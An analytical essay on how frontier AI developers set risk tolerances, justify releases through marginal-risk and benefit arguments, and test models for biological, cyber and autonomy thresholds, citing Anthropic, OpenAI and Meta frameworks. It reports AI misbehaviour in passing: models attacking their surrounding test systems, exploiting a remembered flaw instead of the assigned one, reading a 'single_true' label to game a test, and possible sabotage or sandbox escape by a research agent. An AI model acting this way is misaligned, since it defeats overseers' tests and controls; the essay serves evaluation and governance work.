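The companies defend qualitative wording mainly by saying that nobody can estimate these risks well. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, which leaves room for better methods, and it hopes to become more specific over time. Meta notes that many things besides the model contribute to a catastrophe, and that experts disagree widely about how AI will develop.

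SaferAI's own models of cyberattacks support this defence, because two sets of estimates of the added risk could differ more than tenfold. A company that announced a risk of 1 in 20,000 on such evidence would be claiming to know far more than it does. Readers might also trust the figure because it looks scientific, as they might have trusted xAI's.

But the argument applies more to estimates of a model's risk than to tolerances, which are how much risk a company is willing to impose on other people. A company can decide that it won't accept a 1% yearly chance of a thousand deaths without knowing whether its model's actual risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Uncertainty makes it harder to show that a model meets the limit, which is a reason to keep wide safety margins and to admit when the evidence can't show whether it does.

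OpenAI and xAI also weaken the defence by writing that they do estimate probabilities. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for risks including biological and chemical weapons. xAI writes that it does the same for systemic risks in general, though it adds that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict. The companies could publish these estimates as broad ranges if they are good enough to inform a release. Otherwise, it is unclear what the companies mean when they call a risk acceptable.

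Companies are more willing to propose numbers for things they can measure directly. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested industry-wide capability thresholds. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the closest available equivalent of an IQ score for models. A perplexity threshold would be much easier to check than one based on "meaningful" assistance. But it would be based on general ability, and OpenAI accepts that a measure of intelligence doesn't show whether people can control a model.

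SaferAI's main reply is that a company can weaken an unstated tolerance without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments became weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of changes with its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

Anthropic now records the changes in each version of its policy, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Both measures help when a company edits the text, but much less when it reinterprets the text. For example, a company could treat a doubling of novices' success rate as "significant" help one year and require a fivefold increase the next without changing its framework.

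Outsiders could detect that change from a number only if the company also published how it measured the result. For biological weapons, the most useful first step might therefore be to publish how large an increase in a novice trial would count as "meaningful" or "significant". The company could keep the dangerous details of the task secret, but it would still have to defend the figure, and outsiders could see if the company later raised it.

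## How developers justify the risk they accept

A developer can defend releasing a model that still poses some catastrophic risk by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms, that the model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose, or that the benefits outweigh the risk. The added risk in the second argument is called marginal risk. A model could greatly help novices cause harm and still have little marginal risk if a rival already offered an equally helpful one.

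### Claims that the risk is low

In February 2026, in its first Risk Report under its current policy, Anthropic rated four risks:

| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

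Anthropic considered both the marginal risk of its systems and their "absolute" risk, which it defined as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The absolute test is useful because a company can't pass it by being one small contributor among many. But it doesn't measure the actual risk from the industry, where some developers are less careful.

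The ratings are sound only if Anthropic has found the main ways its models could cause disaster, measured their abilities correctly and kept its safeguards working. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives reason to doubt the measurements. It concludes that Anthropic didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Most autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. METR's objection doesn't show that the risk was high, but it does show that a developer can give a confident rating based on little evidence.

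By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes several failures that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, Anthropic did not apply its biological-weapons filters to traffic from companies that supply human feedback for almost a year, because the traffic was labeled "internal use". This failure involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. In another, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed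 old records after OpenAI's incidents. Neither failure necessarily made a catastrophe more likely, but any risk estimate that assumed these controls were working was wrong.

A risk can be accurately rated "low" and still be unacceptable. According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as the high end of estimates for a catastrophe with a novel biological weapon. The blogger thinks the true risk is higher. British regulators of dangerous transport consider a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and 0.2% is twenty times that. Anthropic's figure seems to describe the whole threat rather than Anthropic's share of it. But if AI models increased a 0.2% risk by only a tenth, they would add 2 in 10,000 a year, which is twice the British limit, and the disaster would be much larger than the accident that limit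 covers.

### Claims that rivals already pose the risk

A marginal-risk argument depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards on each one. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tries all five has a 9.6% chance of success. If a sixth company releases a model that is just as capable and just as well protected, that chance rises to 11.4%. The sixth company has added 1.8 percentage points, almost the full 2% risk of its own model, even though it is no worse than its rivals.

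The result changes if one of the five models has no effective safeguards, perhaps because its weights are public and users have trained away its refusals. The attacker can then get the same help from that model, so the sixth adds almost no risk. A company that relies on marginal risk therefore has to show that an equally capable model is already easy to misuse, not just that rivals' models are equally capable.

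The argument is even weaker for loss of control. A model that might sabotage its developer's safety research is no less dangerous when another company has a similar model, because each company that runs such a model creates another chance of failure.

A developer can also increase the risk from its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that other companies may train on its models' answers, learn from leaked research or attract more investment because Anthropic's products sell well. It isn't sure whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic suggests it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic calls these effects a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. They also complicate estimates of marginal risk, because a company may have helped create some of the risk it treats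 as background.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that if a model needed stronger protection and even interim measures couldn't keep risk at acceptable levels, the company would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any comparable model until its security was good enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the commitment to pause to the first version of the policy.

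A footnote already made an exception to the promise. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

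Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made this reasoning the basis of the whole policy. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do:

1. The world's risk depends on all the leading developers together.
2. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards, less careful developers may continue.
3. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others.
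4. The world may therefore be less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

This is why Anthropic promises only what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do. It still uses its recommendations for the whole industry to guide its own planning and lobbying.

The third step matters most, and it is hard to check. Suppose a careful company's models create a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and its rivals' models together create 4 in 1,000. If the company stops, the total falls from 5 to 4 in 1,000, unless its absence makes the rivals more dangerous. Stopping would raise the total only if the rivals' risk rose by more than a quarter. This could happen if the company's safety research and political influence do a lot to reduce the rivals' risk. But if the company's presence also makes its rivals move faster, the case for continuing is weaker.

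Each company can also make the same argument about the others. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if it didn't commit to an internal pause. OpenAI could therefore cite competition from Anthropic as a reason not to pause, even though Anthropic describes itself as the careful developer.

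Critics object as much to the broken promise as to the reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

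The footnote weakens some of this criticism, since a careful reader could have known that the promise had an exception. But the exception applied only if a rival was at or near a threshold without adequate protection. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it changed the policy in advance because it thought the situation likely. The change therefore went further than the old exception allowed. It also makes future promises less credible, because a conditional commitment is most useful when it has become hard to keep.

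### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three scenarios in which the company's promises depend on its competitors:

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
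| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay |

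A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons plausibly related to automated research. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this second test isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, keeping progress steady. A model could therefore be very dangerous in biology without triggering either promise to delay.

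The scenarios also don't cover what is probably the most likely case, a close race in which Anthropic doesn't know how good its competitors' safeguards are. Neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Outside the three scenarios, it has promised only to consider a pause.

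Anthropic must do more before it relies on marginal risk. If it determines that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it justifies continuing partly by comparison with rivals, its Risk Report must cover four subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or making more capable ones
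- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The company must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's risk analyses. For other reports, the company's executives only have to inform the board and the Trust.

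This rule is a check on management, because people outside it can refuse approval. But management largely controls whether the rule applies. If the company rates the risk as low, it has little need for a marginal-risk argument, and its executives can approve the report themselves. In February, the company rated every risk low or very low, so the disputed rating for automated research also affected whose approval was needed. An independent review of the ratings would make the rule harder to avoid. The Trust has been able to request one since April, but thezvi reports that it didn't for the August report.

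### OpenAI's clause and its relatives

OpenAI keeps a narrower exception in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
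- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Unlike Anthropic's current policy, the clause lets OpenAI act only after an actual event at a rival company, not merely because it fears that rivals might be careless. OpenAI must also announce the change, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is rigorous and whether the added risk is meaningful.

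If two companies both promise to stay safer than each other, as OpenAI does in its last condition, neither can use the other's cuts to justify falling below it, so they can't keep undercutting each other. The condition does much less when a third company has made no such promise. It ties OpenAI to its weakest relevant competitor rather than to a fixed level of safety, so both careful companies could reduce their safeguards until they were only slightly better than the third company's.

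Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta instead builds a comparison into its definition of the Critical level with the phrase "uniquely enable".

### How small additions become a large risk

A rule that limits only the increase from each release can allow the total to grow without limit. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than 20% to the existing risk. After five releases that each use the full allowance, the risk has grown by a factor of:

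1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5

The risk is now about 2.5 in 10,000. Each decision followed the rule, but nobody decided that a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 was acceptable. If five companies each made five such releases, the total risk would be about 95 times the original. The allowance also grows with each release, because it is 20% of the current risk.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk helps against this only if the company measures every change from the same baseline. Even then, one company can't enforce a limit on the risk that others add.

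Developers can reply that this comparison is wrong because, if rivals will release their models anyway, one company's refusal removes only its own contribution and the total risk still grows. A company that continues may develop safeguards that others adopt. Anthropic wants to make such practices easy enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require. On this view, the growing total risk justifies regulation rather than a pause by one company.

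The reply is persuasive when a rival has already released a model and nobody can reverse it, as when the weights are public. It is much weaker when it rests on a prediction that rivals will continue. If every company assumes this about the others, they may all continue even though each would have stopped if the others had. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems. A company that uses this argument should therefore show why it can't avoid those risks, for example by describing its attempts to reach an agreement with its rivals.

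### Claims that the benefits outweigh the risk

In the risk-benefit judgement that its policy requires, Anthropic concluded in February that its continued development passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It gave three kinds of benefit from having a company like itself at the frontier:

- **Useful applications.** Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
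- **Safer practices.** It develops methods for aligning models and preventing misuse, which other companies can copy.
- **Public information.** It publishes evidence about its models' dangers and advises governments.

In August, Anthropic reached the same conclusion. According to the blogger thezvi, it added examples such as its long delay before releasing Mythos Preview widely and its support for state safety laws. Thezvi sees some merit in these claims but doubts Anthropic can be objective about them.

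These benefits may well be real, but they mostly come from Anthropic's position as a leading company rather than from any particular model. The same argument would therefore support almost any release that helped Anthropic keep that position. Anthropic writes that it doesn't want to keep its position regardless of the consequences, but it doesn't state how much risk would be too much. It expects the argument about benefits to matter more if the risks rise.

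A company should also compare a release with its alternatives, not only with having no model at all. Suppose a release would bring $10 billion of benefits and $8 billion of expected harm in a year. It would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But if a three-month delay would let the company halve the harm, the delay would give up about $2.5 billion of benefits and avoid at least $4 billion of expected harm, so immediate release would be the worse choice.

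In February, Anthropic gave no total for either the expected harm or the benefits, though rough figures are possible, at least for the largest risks. thezvi quotes Anthropic's August estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At that rate, a hundredth of a percentage point of added risk would add billions of dollars in expected damage a year. Anthropic could publish such a figure alongside an estimate of a release's value, so that readers could dispute both.

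Monetary calculations don't account for who bears the risk, however. Customers and shareholders receive many of the benefits, but an epidemic would also kill people who had never used the model. A patient can accept a dangerous operation because they stand to gain from it. People exposed to catastrophic AI risk haven't consented in that way, and most of them can't refuse.

### Who should set the tolerance

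Companies know the most about their models, but they also have the strongest interest in assessing the risks leniently. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, writing that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. It says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are adequate. If national regulators do this, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

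Governments have the best claim to decide how much risk the public must bear. They already set risk limits for aircraft and nuclear plants, voters can remove them, and courts can review their decisions. A government can also bind every developer in its territory, which removes much of the collective action problem.

Governments can still choose badly, because they depend on companies for technical information and may tolerate more risk to stay ahead of other countries. An elected government also has no mandate from people abroad, whom a pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system could reach. These are good reasons to require public justification and international agreement, but they don't make a private company's judgement more legitimate.

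Public opinion can guide the choice, although the best-known polls measure people's priorities rather than the probability of harm they would accept. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it.

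These answers suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. They don't show whether the same people would tolerate a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and few people have experience judging such numbers. One respondent might take "proven safe" to mean no risk at all, while another might think of the safety of a passenger aircraft. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative group hears evidence before deciding, could weigh specific probabilities of disaster against specific benefits. A regulator could then use the assembly's decision to set a limit that developers would have to show they meet.

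## How scope and tolerance determine which tests are run

Whoever sets the risk tolerance, the developer has to turn it into a list of tests for each model. The developer might run no tests for catastrophic risk on a model outside the framework's scope. For a covered model, the tolerance determines how well the model must do on a cheap test before the developer runs an expensive one.

### From prediction to decision

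Meta starts by writing down the abilities it expects each frontier model to have, the planned deployment, the intended uses and the compute required. It also looks for similar models, its own or other companies', which it calls the "reference class". It tests these models too, and compares the new model with them throughout development. If every model in the class is poor at hacking and the new one does well, that is a sign that Meta's prediction was wrong. The method works less well when a company changes how it trains its models, because there may then be no existing model similar enough to compare.

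Meta has no fixed set of evaluations because it chooses tests based on a model's earlier results, with good results leading to more tests. Once a model can code reasonably well, Meta would typically test whether it poses cybersecurity risks. At certain levels of ability in cybersecurity, chemistry or biology, Meta starts red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model. This approach keeps the tests relevant as models improve, but if a test is missing from a report, readers can't easily tell whether Meta found it unnecessary or skipped it because it was inconvenient.

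OpenAI's first stage is more uniform. It runs a suite of automated tests, called "Scalable Evaluations", on every covered model, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "Deep Dive", which can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

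If no automated score is high enough, the group may stop testing, so an error at this stage is hard to correct later. Suppose the automated tests flag 80% of the models that cross a threshold, and experts recognise 95% of the flagged ones. Together, the two stages catch 76%. Even perfect experts would catch only 80%, because they never see the other models. A developer should therefore set a low automated score for triggering expert studies and accept that some of those studies will be unnecessary.

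Uplift trials are among the more expensive tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial at the six other companies it examined.

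Trials of this size can detect only large effects. If two of nine people without the model and six of nine people with it wrote a workable plan, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer tests its safeguards. OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment, and for each one it chooses safeguards, a way to measure them and the minimum result they must achieve. If the risk comes from malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the risk comes from a misaligned model, it might argue that the model can't carry out the harm alone, follows instructions reliably, or lacks the permissions it would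 need.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of tests that simulate persistent attackers. An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attacks.

The developer then assesses the residual risk. Meta usually does this by reviewing its threat scenarios again with the safeguards in place. Its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk can then approve the model, require more safeguards or ask for more tests. OpenAI's advisory group has similar options and also considers what other companies' models already make possible. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

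### Why testers remove the safeguards

A developer uses capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it has to run the tests without safeguards. Otherwise, a model that could explain how to make a weapon but refused to would look incapable. The developer might then leave out the filters and security that would matter if someone bypassed the refusals or tried to steal the weights.

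OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses (some companies call this "helpful-only"), at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. For the tests of its High biology threshold, OpenAI instead used models that did refuse, and calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Biology test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
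|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Refusals changed the outcome of the third test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra's first score is equivalent to 38 correct answers and its second to 54, so refusals account for about 16 questions. Random guessing on those, with four choices each, would have added about four correct answers and raised the first score to 70%. Astra needed ten to reach the 80% threshold. Its true score could be above or below that threshold, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

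SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities for OpenAI, left questions the model refused to answer out of its scores. That method would have given about 86% on the same test. Two evaluators can therefore publish quite different scores for the same answers, and these are hard to compare unless the evaluators explain how they treat refusals.

Elicitation requires testers to remove refusals and to give the model enough time, computation and tools. In one of the tests that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical, the model needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser, using up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. A tester who had stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

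Meta assigns its risk levels with "maximum elicitation in mind", though only with the tools planned for the deployment. Stronger elicitation takes more work, and a developer can always try one more prompt or one more week of training. The practical limit should depend on who could misuse the model. A few hours of expert effort may be enough to imitate a lone amateur, but a state or a large criminal group could spend months.

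### Three models from one company

An invented company tracks biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its framework covers every model it deploys, whether to customers or to its own staff. It has built three models:

- a flagship for the public
- a smaller model, distilled from the flagship and also for the public
- a research agent, which is the flagship with extra training and tools, for staff only

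The company gives all three the same automated tests, without refusals.

| Automated test | Score that triggers more tests | Flagship | Distilled model | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 50% | 58% | 46% | 57% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 40% | 45% | 41% | 55% |
| Research engineering | 60% | 48% | 22% | 68% |

The flagship scores high enough on automated biology and hacking tests that the company runs a laboratory trial with novices and asks security experts to see whether the model can break into well-protected software. Both studies confirm the automated results, so the company then tests the model's refusals and the monitoring for misuse.

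The distilled model reaches only the hacking score. It does worse than the flagship on every test, so the company treats the experts' findings about the flagship as an upper limit and doesn't repeat their work. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Sonnet 5, which it found less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also draws on an earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable. This reasoning applies only to capabilities, so the invented company still has to test the distilled model's refusals, which may be weaker than the flagship's.

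The research agent does well on all three tests, but the company skips the novice trial because no outsider can use the agent, and focuses on protecting the agent's weights from theft. The company still asks experts to test the agent's hacking ability, since the agent could hack its way out of its environment. It also studies how much the agent speeds up research and whether the agent would sabotage the work.

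thezvi reports that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model its staff used most in early 2026, Anthropic relied on monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals.

The invented company's list of further tests now looks like this:

| Further test | Flagship | Distilled model | Research agent |
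|---|---|---|---|
| Novice trial in biology | Yes | No | No |
| Expert hacking tests | Yes | Uses the flagship's results | Yes |
| Study of research speed-up | No | No | Yes |
| Refusals and misuse monitoring | Yes | Yes, for hacking | No |
| Unauthorised actions by the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including sabotage |

If the company redefined "deploy" to mean only release to the public, the last column would disappear. The research agent would also lose its automated tests, so the company might never learn that its most capable model at both hacking and research was already running on the company's own systems. The lists for the other two models would stay the same, and an outsider reading reports on the public models would not notice the change.

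A change in the tolerance would affect the distilled model instead. Suppose the company uses the tolerance from the earlier biological-weapons example, which let a model multiply each group's chance of success by up to 3 before it needed safeguards. If the company halved the acceptable rise in risk, the largest multiplier would be 2. Its experts might match a multiplier of 3 to a score of 50% on the laboratory test and a multiplier of 2 to a score of 45%. The distilled model, at 46%, would then need a closer study in biology and perhaps safeguards. The company might be able to reuse the flagship's novice trial, but if the flagship gave novices dangerous uplift in that trial, the result wouldn't show whether the smaller model was safe. The company would then have to pay for another trial or add the safeguards without one.

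### How OpenAI found Astra Critical

OpenAI's old automated tests were no longer useful for judging whether a model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, because models had become too good at them. OpenAI replaced them with four public benchmarks and two of its own, and added expert-led studies.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort level OpenAI tried. But some of these flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead.

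OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text to do it. It also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. This result is better evidence than the perfect score because Astra can't have memorised the answers.

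To test a whole attack on a fully protected product, which neither benchmark does, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, along with their source code and ordinary research tools. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra's first successful attack on the browser was against a version that lacked some of the protections in the public release. When the experts discovered this, they asked the model to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a malicious file. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and within 12 hours had used its findings to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

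Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and it found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, though it could have used these results to argue that Astra didn't meet the first condition, unaided attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Its expert studies covered only one browser and one operating system, and it doesn't define "many" or "hardened" precisely. The decision still seems right, because an attacker who can break into one popular browser can reach a very large number of people, and testers had only limited time to look for more.

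The finding triggered a rule that OpenAI had not finished writing. Its framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model got that far. ailabwatch had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI didn't revise the framework in time, and instead described Astra's safeguards in blog posts and the system card.

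OpenAI tested those safeguards against misuse and misalignment. When given prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead, much as its agents had done to Hugging Face. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

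### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. It has judged that several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Concluding that a model has reached CB-1 is now almost routine, but concluding that one has not reached CB-2 was already difficult in June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.

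*Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card for that release, calls the finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

A model could give that much help and remain below the CB-2 threshold because Anthropic had recently changed the threshold's definition. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical commentary on a model released in May, explains that CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to the old wording, so the model might well have reached CB-2 under it.

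The new wording also calls for different tests. A developer could test whether a model significantly helps a capable team by comparing teams with and without it. The new threshold depends more on the judgement of leading specialists. Anthropic's change is reasonable if the shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to building a novel weapon. The commentary expresses doubt that it is, and a model could plausibly help a team in other ways, such as by saving it months of routine work.

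Anthropic released the next model of this class on 1 September in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has additional protections in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Tests of the underlying model's capabilities therefore apply to both versions, but Anthropic has to assess the residual risk of each separately.

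*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, finds that Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 relied mostly on red-teaming by people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. They urge Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

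A specialist can recognise a good idea that no answer key contains, so expert judgement isn't necessarily worse than an automated score. But outsiders can't easily repeat an expert's assessment, and the result depends on which specialists took part and how long they spent with the model. An independent assessment would help most when the company itself finds the judgement unclear.

### When tests can't rule a threshold out

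Developers often respond to inconclusive tests by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its third level of safeguards because, according to a summary of the model's *System card*, it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology for the same reason. Three of Astra's four scores were above the cutoff, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies with novices might reverse the finding.

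This kind of precaution is relatively easy to take when the company already has the safeguards. If the precaution is mistaken, some customers get unnecessary refusals. It is much harder to take at a higher threshold, where the company may have to stop training or build protections that don't exist yet. Companies therefore have a reason to become less cautious as the possible harm grows. OpenAI was cautious anyway in August, when it acted on the mere possibility that Astra was Critical. Anthropic did not do the same for Mythos 5 on CB-2, although it found the judgement unclear.

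A developer can most easily show that a model is below a threshold when the model fails at something simpler than the dangerous task. OpenAI used this approach for its Critical threshold in biology. In one of its four tests, the model is given measurements for about half of a set of mutations in a human protein and has to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.60 cutoff OpenAI had set. Designing a dangerous new pathogen would be much harder, so a model that does badly on this test probably can't design one. Astra also fell short on the other three tests.

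However, this argument only works while models fail the tests. Passing the protein test wouldn't show that a model could design a pathogen, so OpenAI would need harder tests to find out. Where to set the thresholds is also unclear. OpenAI says setting them is difficult, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Tests can go wrong in less predictable ways too. OpenAI is retiring one in which a model picks from five candidates the protein that binds to a target. OpenAI hadn't told the model that only one was correct, but some earlier versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI found the mistake by reading transcripts of the tests. A developer that looked only at scores would have missed it.

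Anthropic was running out of AI research tests that models fail. It therefore relied on the survey of 16 employees for Opus 4.6, and admitted in February 2026 that it had become harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

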